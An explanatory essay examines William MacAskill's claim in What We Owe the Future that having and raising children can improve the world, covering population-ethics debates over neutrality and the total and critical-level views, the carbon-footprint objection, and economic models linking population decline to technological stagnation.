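# MacAskill's argument that having children can benefit the long-term future

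## What does MacAskill claim about having children?

In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, William MacAskill claims that having children and raising them well can make the world better. MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher, and was an associate professor at the University of Oxford when the book came out. He is also a founder of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The book defends longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. His reasons are that future people count morally, that there could be a great many of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. Most of the book deals with large dangers, such as engineered pandemics, war between great powers and AI systems that pursue the wrong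 goals. A few pages discuss whether to have children.

The claim belongs to population ethics, the study of how to evaluate acts that change who is born, how many people are born and how well they live. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, uses parenthood to show why the subject needs its own principles. Utilitarians agree that if the number of people who will ever exist is fixed, the aim is to maximize those people's total wellbeing. But a couple who have a child add a person who would otherwise never have existed, and the agreed aim doesn't settle whether adding that person is an improvement.

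MacAskill thinks having children can be beneficial in two ways. The intrinsic benefit is the value of the child's own good life, apart from its effects on anyone else. The instrumental benefit is the good the child does for other people, for instance by paying taxes, inventing things or improving a society's values. Neither idea amounts to pronatalism, the view that society should encourage people to have children or promote higher birth rates, although they are easy to confuse with it. The writer Nadia Asparouhova thinks longtermism can be understood as pronatalist, though not explicitly or uniformly so.

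### The claim in the book

MacAskill's main passage on having children is in the chapter on population ethics (pp. 187–188). He writes that when children grow up, "they contribute to public goods through their taxes ...", and they work out and argue for new ideas about how to live and organise society (quoted in Eric Schliesser's critical review, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, 2023). Schliesser reports that on the next page MacAskill adds that a sufficiently good life is also good for the child who lives it.

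MacAskill suggests that people could once again see having kids as "a way of positively contributing to the world". He presents raising a family as one way to live a good life, alongside helping the people around you, giving to charity or doing socially valuable work. The comparison doesn't imply that someone who chooses one of these has failed by leaving out the others.

He returns to the subject in the book's practical advice, which he adapted as an essay for *Noema* magazine, *How To Do The Most Good*. He calls career choice by far the most important decision for a reader's lifetime impact. He also recommends donations and lists three other personal decisions that seem to him particularly high-impact: political activism, spreading good ideas and having children. He advises readers to "consider" having children. He thinks people sometimes overemphasise the negative effects and leave out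 the benefits altogether. Children will produce carbon emissions, he says, but they may also innovate, contribute to society and press for political change, and if their parents bring them up well they can help create a better future.

In the essay, MacAskill also makes the stronger claim that the risk of technological stagnation alone is enough to make the net long-term effect of having more children positive. Stagnation means a long period in which technological and economic progress nearly stops. In the book, he calls it entirely plausible that such a period could last for hundreds or thousands of years. He fears it mainly because a stagnant civilisation would be exposed for longer to the risk of extinction or collapse. The book discusses family size because fewer births mean fewer people to do the research that keeps progress going.

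### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. If a person has a sufficiently good life, that life is good for the person, and its existence makes the world better.
2. People also benefit others: they pay taxes that fund public goods, they build infrastructure, and they develop and spread new ideas.
3. These benefits can outweigh the costs that a child brings, carbon emissions included.
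4. So having children, and raising them well, can make the world better.

The first step combines two claims, and someone could accept the first but reject the second. Almost anyone will grant that a happy person's life is good for that person. Population ethicists disagree about whether adding one more happy person makes the world better, and MacAskill spends much of the chapter arguing that it does. He needs this view mainly for his argument about human extinction, and his conclusion about having children is a by-product. If good lives add value to the world, extinction would be an enormous loss because it would prevent all the good lives still to come.

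The word "sufficiently" also limits the claim. MacAskill does not hold that every additional life is an improvement, and his argument does not support having a child whose life would be miserable. The argument does not specify how good a life must be, so it covers fewer births if the threshold is set well above a life worth living.

Let *W* be the value of the child's own life, *B* the good the child does for others, and *E* the harm the child does, including harm from emissions. MacAskill's third step is that *W* + *B* can be greater than *E*. His remark about stagnation is bolder, since it implies that *B* is greater than *E* over the long term even if *W* is zero. The argument therefore has two independent supports. Someone who sees no moral gain in adding a happy person to the world can still accept the conclusion because of what that person will do for others, and someone who doubts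 the economics can accept it because of the child's own happiness, provided the harms are small enough.

That sum leaves out *O*, the value of the good that parents could have done instead with the time and money they spend raising a child. Having a child improves the world compared with simply not having one if *W* + *B* exceeds *E*. It is the best use of the parents' resources only if *W* + *B* − *E* exceeds *O*, which is a much harder test, and MacAskill does not say that having children passes it.

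### The carbon argument he was answering

MacAskill was writing against the idea that having children is wrong, or at least regrettable, because of their carbon footprint. Olsaretti (2025), in *My Child Whose Emissions*, sets out a strict version of this idea, in which having even one child is morally on a par with "eco-gluttony" for people in affluent societies, and both are impermissible. It starts from what the paper calls the Attribution Claim: emissions from having a child count towards the carbon footprint of whoever chose to have the child, just as emissions from that person's own consumption do, and in a sense that bears on moral responsibility.

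Much of the idea's popular appeal comes from a 2017 comparison of personal actions by Wynes and Nicholas, in which having one fewer child reduced emissions far more than any other action. The essay *No, having children won't destroy the environment* traces that result to 2009 work by Murtaugh and Schlax, who counted the emissions of all the child's expected descendants as well as the child's own.

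MacAskill replied most plainly in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on 7 July 2022, some weeks before the book came out (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He described a current norm that it is bad to have kids because of the carbon footprint, and objected that this "only looks at one side of the ledger". He said that people do emit carbon dioxide, with bad effects, but they also innovate, and some of them may become what he called moral changemakers. He also listed the happy lives people lead as an "intrinsic benefit".

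The reply applies the Attribution Claim, without disputing it, to the benefits of having children. If we attribute a child's emissions to the parents, it seems we should also attribute the child's taxes and ideas to them. Anyone who attributes the emissions of great-grandchildren to a couple likewise needs a reason not to credit the couple with what those great-grandchildren invent. This is a fair point about consistency, and it is enough to defeat an argument that considers only emissions. It does not settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms, which depends on evidence about innovation and future emissions.

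The image of a ledger also depends on the assumption that a benefit to one person can cancel a harm to another. A defender of the carbon argument could reject that assumption and say that a child's taxes at home do not excuse parents in a rich country for adding to the warming that ruins a farmer's harvest elsewhere. MacAskill is more willing than most to add up benefits and harms across people. He told Cowen that he is not a utilitarian, but that utilitarianism is the view he is most inclined to argue for in seminar rooms, and that he tries to give some weight to several moral theories. Readers who think of emissions as an injury to particular victims will find his reply less persuasive than readers who think of them as a harm that benefits to other people can offset.

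Elsewhere in the *Noema* essay, MacAskill gives figures that suggest personal emissions are small compared with what a person can avert by donating. Going vegetarian averts about 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which he puts at roughly a tenth of his own footprint. At his rate, a person would emit some 640 tonnes over 80 years. According to the best estimate he knows of, donating about $3,000 to the Clean Air Task Force, a group that promotes neglected clean energy technologies, averts an expected 3,000 tonnes a year. He does not make the comparison with children, but on these numbers one such donation would offset a child's lifetime emissions more than four times over. This calculation leaves out the child's descendants and depends heavily on a single favourable estimate of what the charity achieves.

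### The limits of the claim

MacAskill claims that having children can be good, but he does not claim that anyone has a duty to have them. In the essay he calls it "a deeply personal decision" in which concern for the future is one consideration among many, and he told Cowen that people in general should make their own reproductive choices. In the book he writes that governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception.

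Cowen questioned MacAskill on the difference between saying that having children is good and saying that it is a duty. He suggested that MacAskill must be comfortable with subsidies for births, to which MacAskill seemed to assent, and then argued that a tax on not having children would be the same policy. MacAskill replied that he thinks it good for people to donate to charity, but that this is very different from thinking the state should lock up those who don't. Such coercion, he said, could easily be both bad in itself and counterproductive. The analogy works against punishing people who don't have children, but it is less clear that it works against a mild tax, since many governments already give tax relief for donations, and people who do not donate in effect pay more.

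MacAskill also treats raising fertility as a lower priority than preventing extinction. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he imagined a very successful fertility programme that raised the world's population by 10 percent, which he put at about a billion extra people. He compared this with the loss if humanity went extinct, which he measured in "trillions upon trillions of lives". He said the focus should overwhelmingly be on how many people might exist in the future.

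A report summarised in What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* gives an expected total of at least 100 trillion future lives, even on the conservative assumption that humanity stays on Earth. A billion is one hundred-thousandth of that. So if future lives are on average about as good as the lives the programme would add, cutting the risk of extinction by roughly one chance in 100,000 would be worth as much as the extra billion people. The report also gives a more speculative estimate of 10^30 lives, on which an equally valuable reduction in risk would be too small to detect.

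This comparison counts only the extra people themselves and ignores what they would go on to do. MacAskill said, though, that the question of how many people should be alive today is really driven by the effect on humanity's long-term flourishing. For a longtermist, the child's own happy life is a real benefit but a tiny one compared with the whole future, so his argument depends mostly on the instrumental benefit, above all on the claim that more people make stagnation less likely. If that claim fails, having children may still be good, but it loses most of its connection to the long-term future.

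MacAskill's own plans show how he weighs having children against other ways of doing good. Cowen asked whether someone of his influence should give up having children, and made clear that he hoped MacAskill would have them. MacAskill replied that having a family would be good, and perhaps a good signal to others, but would take time away from other things he could be doing. He was not planning to have children at the time because he had never felt particularly drawn to it, and he counted being able to do more good as a further benefit. In the notation above, he judged *O* to be large in his own case. This is consistent with his argument, which never placed having children above every alternative. His answer is weak evidence for anything more, since his main reason was his lack of inclination and the good he could do elsewhere was an additional one.

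MacAskill seems neither to have withdrawn the claim since 2022 nor to have argued for it again at length. His interviews in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about the transition to superintelligent AI, which he works on with colleagues at the research organisation Forethought. He has, however, returned to the underlying theory, and now proposes a new position in population ethics, the saturation view, as an answer to some of the field's worst problems. A change of theory could alter how much value he assigns to an additional happy life, but it would not affect what he said in 2022 about taxes, inventions and the danger of stagnation.

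## Does a happy child's existence make the world better in itself?

Many people share the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. They would still agree that a child's happiness matters once the child exists. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the view in 1973, writing, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Public bodies often take neutrality for granted. An essay in The Economist cites Britain's clinical guidelines on infertility treatment, which include the benefits to the mother but exclude the value of the child who might result.

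*Population Ethics* sets out two principles that together imply neutrality. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that we can't compare how well off a person is if they exist with how well off they are if they don't. If both hold, existing isn't better for the child than never existing, so the birth improves the world only if someone else benefits. To avoid this conclusion, Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who founded modern population ethics, suggested that existence might be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Similarly, people can feel lucky to be alive without thinking that the never-born are unlucky.

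The same principles imply that creating a wretched life is no worse than creating nobody, which hardly anyone believes. Many defenders of neutrality therefore adopt the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. MacAskill objects that any argument that creating a miserable life is bad would also support the claim that creating a happy one is good (p. 172). In a detailed critique of the chapter, Magnus Vinding denies this, arguing that suffering is a problem for whoever suffers, but the absence of happiness is not a problem if nobody exists to be deprived of it.

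MacAskill also gives the example of his young nephews and nieces. He imagines them going on to live rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that their existence makes the world a little better. Vinding fairly points out that these children already exist, so the intuition may be about lives continuing rather than starting.

Surveys don't settle the matter, and small changes in the question seem to change the answers a great deal. MacAskill cites a 2022 study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Yet participants in the same study thought on average that a population needs at least three happy people for every unhappy one before its existence is better than its non-existence. In a pilot that asked about creating a new world, the median answer rose to 100 to one. A 2020 study by the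 economist Dean Spears found that nearly three-quarters of participants saw a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy, but *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* argues that confounding factors invalidate the result.

### The argument from two possible children

MacAskill's most careful argument against neutrality doesn't depend on finding happy lives intuitively valuable. He takes it from John Broome, the Oxford philosopher who supervised his doctorate and who tried hard to preserve neutrality before giving it up. In MacAskill's version (pp. 176–177), a woman who is thinking of having a child has a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life but will suffer from migraines. If she waits until she has taken supplements, she will have a different child, who will be free of them. She could also have no child.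 The argument then runs:

1. If neutrality is true, having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child.
2. If neutrality is true, having the healthy child is also exactly as good as having no child.
3. So having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having the healthy child.
4. But having the healthy child is plainly better, so neutrality is false.

It matters that both children would have good lives. In a 2023 review of the book, B.V.E. Hyde retells the example as a choice between a life of suffering and a life of bliss. That version is much weaker, because most defenders of neutrality already say that a life of suffering makes the world worse.

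MacAskill's argument shows that two lives at different levels of wellbeing can't both be exactly as good as no life. At most one level can be neutral, with lives above it making the world better and lives below it making the world worse. But the argument doesn't establish where that level is. If it is below the life with migraines, both children improve the world. If it is above the healthy child's life, neither does, although the healthy child is still the better choice. To conclude that ordinary happy children make the world better, MacAskill also has to claim that the neutral level is below theirs.

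### Who the future people will be

Step 4 may seem odd because waiting doesn't help the child with migraines, who would never exist. Parfit called the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the non-identity problem. It applies to much more than vitamin deficiencies. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and MacAskill puts that sperm's chance of fertilising the egg at one in two hundred million. Any event that slightly changes the time of conception will produce a different person. MacAskill says people are "like clumsy gods" (p. 174), changing the course of history with each passing moment.

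A few generations after a climate policy enacted today, almost everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have existed without it, so the policy won't have made them better off. Yet most of us think a cooler planet with happier people is a better result. MacAskill takes this as further evidence against neutrality, because if adding people were always neutral, replacing a less happy population with a happier one would achieve nothing.

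The philosopher Pete Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, offers a way to keep the judgement about climate without accepting MacAskill's conclusion. People can owe something to "those who come after us", whoever they turn out to be, just as a school can owe its next intake a safe building before anyone has enrolled. This works well when the number of future people is fixed. It gives no guidance on choices that change the number, such as having a child, because a duty to whoever comes does not settle whether it would be better for more people to come.

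### Two ways to rescue neutrality

Steps 1 and 2 assume that if one outcome is neither better nor worse than another, the two are equally good. A defender of neutrality can reject this. Two novels may be so different that neither is better. If they were equally good, correcting a misprint in one would make it better than the other, but it usually doesn't. Similarly, having either child might be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to having no child, even though having the healthy child is better than having the child with migraines. In that case, the argument fails at its first step.

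The problem with this reply is that it extends incomparability to cases where existing people are worse off. Suppose a couple's combined wellbeing is 100 without a child. With a child, they could stay at 100 and the child could have a modest but good life at 20, or they could drop to 90 and the child could flourish at 80. The outcome with the flourishing child is surely better than the one with the modest child. If having the flourishing child were worse than having no child, having the modest child would be worse still, and neutrality rules that out. So the couple's loss of 10 does not make the outcome worse than having no child, even though the only other change, adding the child, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this sort of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out real harms. *Population Ethics* also objects that if a world with any number of good lives is incomparable with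 an empty one, a world full of flourishing people is no better than a barren rock.

A more moderate version limits incomparability to a range of wellbeing. Lives inside the range are neither better nor worse than no life, and lives above it improve the world. *Population Ethics* describes this critical range theory as less open to severe objections than its rivals. The theory also largely supports MacAskill's argument, since a child whose life goes well enough to be above the range makes the world better.

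Another reply appeals to reasons rather than outcomes. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, and Frick's later work explains it by arguing that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existing. Similarly, if you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. In the same way, if a child exists, there is a reason to see that it lives well, but there is no reason to create a child just so that it can live well. On this view, creating a miserable child is wrong because it sets a standard that the parent then fails to meet. Wolfendale makes a simpler version of the point about the migraines, which is that if you have a child, you should have the one who won't suffer from them.

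This explains the mother's choice, but it has an awkward consequence for ordinary parents. Every pregnancy carries some chance of a life of terrible suffering. On Frick's account, that chance is a reason against having a child, while the much larger chance of a happy life is no reason to have one. Parents can then justify the risk only by their own interests or those of other people. Frick's claim also doesn't refute MacAskill's by itself. Even if nobody has a reason to create happy people, the world could still be better for containing them, unless people always have some reason to bring about what is better.

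Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts that Broome's argument refutes unrestricted neutrality, and proposes instead that adding people is neutral only if no other available outcome would be better still for those same people. This restriction deals with a parent who could give one child either a good life or a better one. It doesn't obviously help with the migraine case, since waiting wouldn't benefit the child who has the migraines. It also makes the value of a birth depend on what else the parents could have done, which many philosophers consider a defect in a ranking of outcomes.

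### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

If good lives do add value, how much do they add? The simplest answer is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains a larger sum of wellbeing. For *N* people with average wellbeing *Q*,

value = *N* × *Q*.

A wellbeing of zero means a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A child with a wellbeing of 80 adds 80 to the total, the same increase as if existing people gained 80 units between them.

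The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. This conclusion is hard to avoid just by abandoning the total view, because Parfit also reached it by small, plausible steps. Suppose there are 100 people at wellbeing 100. Adding another 100 people at 80 harms no one, so the result seems no worse. Moving everyone to 91 then raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so this seems better. The new world has twice as many people as the first but a lower quality of life, and repeating the steps eventually leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living.

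Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* compares this part of the book to a mugging, in which a philosopher uses innocent premises to make someone accept an absurd conclusion. Distrust of long chains of argument is reasonable, but 29 philosophers and economists, including MacAskill, published a joint statement in 2021 saying that if an approach to population ethics entails the repugnant conclusion, this "is not sufficient to conclude that the approach is inadequate". One reason is that impossibility theorems show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle people find compelling. The signatories did not endorse the total view.

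Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, worries that readers will miss this distinction. MacAskill mentions the statement (p. 180), and Plant thinks this may give the false impression of a grudging consensus behind the total view, which many philosophers still consider a non-starter. More broadly, Plant objects that MacAskill calls his premises simple and not particularly controversial, then defends the total view in about four pages and dismisses neutrality without giving the case for it. MacAskill needs the claim that hypothetical people count, including a child whom a couple may never have, and not just the obvious-sounding claim that future people count.

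In MacAskill's defence, he was writing for the general public, and he acknowledges deep disagreement among philosophers (p. 186). His claim about children is also easier to defend than the total view, because many theories that reject the total view still imply that a sufficiently happy child improves the world. But Plant is right about the presentation, because a reader who read only the opening chapter would not know how much depends on a disputed answer to this section's question.

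### Setting a critical level

MacAskill's considered position is not quite the total view. He prefers a critical level view, on which adding a person improves the world only if their lifetime wellbeing exceeds a set positive level. With a critical level *c*, the formula becomes

value = *N* × (*Q* − *c*).

When *c* is zero, this is the total view. MacAskill puts the level at "low but positive" (p. 187). He bases this on moral uncertainty, the idea that someone unsure which moral theory is true should act on a compromise between the theories, weighted by how likely each is. He relies on work by his colleagues Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord.

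As a hypothetical example, suppose someone gives the total view a probability of 50%, a critical level view with *c* = 10 a probability of 20%, and neutrality 30%. The weighted value of a new life at wellbeing *w* is then 0.5*w* + 0.2(*w* − 10) + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7*w* − 2, which is positive whenever *w* is above about 2.9. Neutrality reduces the value of a good life but doesn't cancel it, and the critical level view raises the threshold slightly above zero. The method relies on the controversial assumption that a unit of value means the same thing in each theory.

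A positive level changes which option is better in an example that critics have used against the book. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Rupert Read and Émile Torres imagine a world of 100 people, each with a happiness of 100. One option is to double everyone's happiness, and the other is to add 20,000 people with a happiness of only 1 each. They argue that MacAskill must prefer the second option because he thinks more of a good thing is better. Most people, they say, would see at once that this preference is wrong.

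On the total view they are correct, because the crowded world scores 30,000 and the happier one 20,000. With a critical level of *c*, the scores are 30,000 − 20,100*c* and 20,000 − 100*c*, which are equal when *c* is 0.5.

| Critical level *c* | Double everyone's happiness | Add 20,000 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 19,950 | 19,950 |
| 1 | 19,900 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 19,500 | −70,500 |

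On a scale where the original people are at 100, a threshold of just over 0.5 is enough to reverse the result. Read and Torres's objection therefore applies to the total view and to critical levels very close to zero, but not to every view on which good lives add value. They could repair the example by making the extra people slightly happier. If the threshold *c* is 1 and the newcomers are at 2, adding them is once again the better outcome. A critical level moves the repugnant conclusion up to lives just above the threshold, where it may be less repugnant, but doesn't eliminate it.

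Raising the threshold has a drawback too. If the threshold *c* is 10, adding 1,000 people at wellbeing 5 lowers the value of the world by 5,000, while adding ten people in torment at −100 lowers it by only 1,100. The theory therefore implies that it is better to create the ten tormented people than the thousand whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. It gets worse as the threshold rises, which is a good reason to keep the threshold low.

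None of this makes much difference to a typical couple's decision, because their child will probably live well. A child whose wellbeing is around 80 contributes 80 on the total view and 75 if *c* is 5. The theories differ sharply when applied to enormous numbers of barely tolerable lives.

### The risk of a bad life

Vinding's critique challenges the claim that a happy child's existence probably makes the world better in itself. Vinding thinks the chapter skips the most important question, which is whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones at all. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of lives in agony, and Vinding says MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his own view. Vinding adds that the calculation based on moral uncertainty leaves out asymmetric theories, which would count the chance of misery against a birth and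 nothing in its favour.

MacAskill replied that a single chapter for general readers couldn't cover everything. He added that views on which no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering have their own extreme implication, namely that preventing a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of one life of suffering is better than guaranteeing a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding answered that this objection mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. But a prospective parent can't separate the two, because the risk that a child will have a terrible life is small but never zero. On the strictest view, that risk outweighs any happiness the child could have.

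Less strict views are compatible with MacAskill's claim. A survey he commissioned suggests that around 10% of people worldwide have lives below neutral wellbeing (p. 201), or about one person for every nine at or above neutral. That ratio meets the three-to-one standard in the Caviola study but not the 100-to-one standard from the pilot. Parents who can offer a child better prospects than the world average would do better on either test. This argument would have strengthened the chapter, because MacAskill's conclusion about children depends on both whether happiness counts and how heavily suffering counts.

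### Did utilitarianism go wrong with Sidgwick?

The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, attacks the idea of adding up possible lives by tracing its history. He points out that the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, wanted to limit population growth. Francis Place took legal risks in the 1820s to publish advice on contraception. Quiggin says they cared about the existing community and the children who would actually be born, and gave no weight to hypothetical extra people. But *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), by the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, held that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. Quiggin thinks Sidgwick asserted this without really arguing for it, and that longtermism is the bizarre result.

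The history is weaker evidence than it looks. The early utilitarians accepted Thomas Malthus's claim that unchecked population growth would reduce most people to subsistence. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to favour smaller families, even if they think every happy life adds value. The early utilitarians also did not work out a rival theory. MacAskill notes, in a passage Schliesser quotes, that they discussed population ethics only briefly.

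The philosopher Chris Bertram objected to Quiggin that almost any policy changes who is born, so there is no clear line between children who will exist and hypothetical ones. Quiggin answered with the example of parents considering another child. He said they should ask whether the family would be happier with or without the child, counting the child equally if it is born and giving it no weight if it is not.

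The answer then depends on whether "happier" means a larger total or a higher average. If it means a larger total, a child's happiness counts in favour of having the child, as Sidgwick said. If it means a higher average, three people with a happiness level of 80 would make their family worse by having a child at 76, even if the child loved being alive and made the others no less happy. A miserable family could improve its average by having a slightly less miserable child. Quiggin also argues that the impossibility theorems show that the search for a complete and consistent theory is hopeless. That is a good reason to be less confident in the total view, but it applies equally to the average view and to neutrality.

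## Do more children make life better for everyone else?

MacAskill's second reason for having children is the good they do for other people, so it holds whether or not the child's own happiness counts as an improvement. Once they are working, they pay taxes that support retired people, and when a country has more taxpayers, each one pays less for things whose cost doesn't rise with population, such as medical research. But schools and hospitals cost more when more people use them, and every child uses them for years before paying any tax. The link between a birth and the long-term future is innovation, as MacAskill argues in his chapter on stagnation.

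### From falling births to stagnation

The chapter starts from the premise that new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Albert Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working in a patent office, whereas the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to find the Higgs boson, took thousands of people and nearly $5 billion to build. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill draws on research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that research effort has to rise eightfold with each doubling of technology. MacAskill uses a more cautious fourfold rise. If effort stayed constant and one doubling took 35 years, the next would take 140 years and the one after that 560.

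Progress hasn't slowed that much, because research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, by MacAskill's estimate. About fifteen times as many people now live where they could contribute to research at the frontier, and the share of them who do research has risen about thirtyfold. On one set of assumptions in the notes, 77% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive today.

The share of people doing research cannot grow forever, and neither can the population, because birth rates are falling almost everywhere. MacAskill compares a shrinking world to one that relies on Switzerland for all its new technology (p. 155, quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*).

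The argument's final step is that slow progress is dangerous. People can already build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens, but they have no reliable defence against either. A civilisation stuck at this level of technology would face the same risks century after century. MacAskill adds in a note that these risks would be purely additional, because people would still have to survive the dangers of later technologies once progress resumed.

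### Jones's model of a shrinking world

Much of the economics behind the chapter comes from Charles Jones of Stanford University. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens to living standards when the population declines. In his simplest model, everyone has some chance of discovering something, so the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people. Let *g* be today's growth rate and *η* the rate at which the population falls. After *t* years,

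growth rate = *g* × e^(−*ηt*).

All future growth then adds up to *g*/*η*. This sum is in logarithms, so income per person levels off at

final income = today's income × e^(*g*/*η*).

Suppose that ideas and income grow 2% a year now and the population falls 1% a year. Future growth then adds up to 0.02/0.01 = 2 in log terms, so incomes eventually level off at e², or about 7.4, times what they are today. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

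This version leaves out the premise that ideas get harder to find. With that premise and the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, the same growth rates give a final income only about 1.9 to 2.4 times today's. The table, which shows incomes as multiples of today's, uses the lower figure and adds a case with a constant population.

| Years from now | Population left if it falls 1% a year | Income if ideas get no harder to find | Income if ideas get harder to find | Income if ideas get harder but population is constant |
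|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 5% | 6.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 7.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

The last column is a problem for MacAskill's argument. With a constant population, income rises without limit, but its growth drops below 0.3% a year within a century. Losing almost two-thirds of the population over that century makes people only about 12% poorer than they would otherwise have been. Steady income growth requires a growing population, and on these estimates each 1% of population growth supports only about a third of 1% of income growth. To keep incomes rising 1% a year, the population would have to double every 23 years. Extra births can therefore delay stagnation but not prevent it permanently. A delay could still be valuable if it gave people time to develop a technology that solved the problem.

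In Jones's model, births have benefits that parents don't take into account. A new idea can help everyone in the world, while the inventor's parents receive almost none of the gain, so people may have fewer children than would be best for everyone. In the model, a society that corrects this shortfall early enough can have a growing population and rising incomes indefinitely. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

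The historical evidence for a link between population and progress is suggestive but rough. The economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age and found that by 1500 the more populous regions had more advanced technology. Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, and the people of tiny Flinders Island died out. But MacAskill acknowledges that the regions didn't start equal, since Mesopotamia already had agriculture.

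Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats Jones's model as a forecast, although Jones says explicitly that his results are not one. He adds that neither really considers what would happen if much of the world's population had a Swiss level of education. This is a good objection, because by MacAskill's own count, fewer than half of the world's people live in countries where they could contribute to frontier research. Doubling the number who can would offset about 70 years of population decline at 1% a year. Jones has raised the same possibility elsewhere. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* includes a passage on how many talented researchers the world has missed because of underdevelopment in China and India and barriers to women inventors. Expanding education would be a one-off gain, but it could last for generations, and it would help people who already exist.

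### How far could the population fall?

The 1% decline in the example is not extreme. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculate what would happen if fertility everywhere settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. They don't expect the decline to continue to the last couple, but they worry that a few centuries of it could leave a population too small to sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster that a larger one could. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300.

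In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue more broadly that "progress comes from people". A reviewer in the conservative religious magazine First Things (*Can Liberals Be Pronatalists?*) agrees that past progress depended on population growth, but replies that progress also lowers fertility. Better careers, more leisure and more things to buy make parenthood less attractive by comparison, as Spears and Geruso admit. The reviewer expects that population decline will eventually halt progress, and that the pressures that once led people to have large families will then return.

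This reply shows that a general rise in births may be hard to sustain, because the resulting prosperity pushes births back down, but it doesn't show that an extra child contributes nothing. MacAskill also expects stagnation to end eventually, when a culture emerges that restarts growth. He worries about how many centuries of exposure to extinction risk would come first.

### From a population to one child

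Even if a billion extra people would make stagnation less likely, a couple deciding whether to have a child would add only one. MacAskill's test for this sort of question, as Plant summarises it, is that the long-term value of an outcome equals its significance (how good it is on average) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have happened anyway).

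Jones's simplest model gives a rough figure for significance. If 8 billion people produce an income of $100 trillion a year, and their ideas raise it by 2% a year, then an average person adds 0.02 × 40 / 8 billion, or one ten-billionth, to world income over a 40-year working life. That is about $10,000 a year, shared among everybody on Earth. Most people will invent nothing important and a few will contribute a huge amount, but would-be parents can't tell which their child will be, so the average is a reasonable starting point.

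The persistence of this gain is less certain. If ideas never get harder to find, the gain lasts forever. If each doubling of income takes eight times the effort of the last, the gain shrinks to an eighth of its original share of income by the time incomes double, because whoever finds an idea early leaves only harder ones for everyone else. The gain shrinks because its contingency is limited, meaning that in most fields someone else would have made the same discovery later. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection.

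A delay can still matter a great deal on longtermist assumptions. Adding one person's 40 years of work to the work of 8 billion others brings technological progress forward by about a sixth of a second. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% annual risk of extinction until it reaches some safer level of technology. Getting there a sixth of a second sooner cuts the total risk by five in a trillion. If there would otherwise be 100 trillion future lives, as the book's supporting material estimates, that reduction saves 500 lives in expectation, far more than the child's own.

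The weak point is the assumption that faster progress makes people safer. Astral Codex Ten objects that we should want to avoid stagnation only if we are sure of speeding up good technologies and not dangerous ones, and that we never are. MacAskill's note about additional risk partly answers this, because if people will face the later dangers anyway, waiting only prolongs the present ones. But slower progress might give governments time to prepare. If faster progress makes the later dangers even slightly worse, the gain of 500 lives could become a loss. The calculation shows that one child's expected effect could be large, but not that it would be good.

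### If AI replaces human researchers

In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill writes that a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, wouldn't be stagnating. He put the chance of such AI at perhaps 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. He also considered cloning or genetically engineering exceptional scientists, but expected laws and social norms to prevent it. His argument about births applies to a world where no such breakthrough arrives in time.

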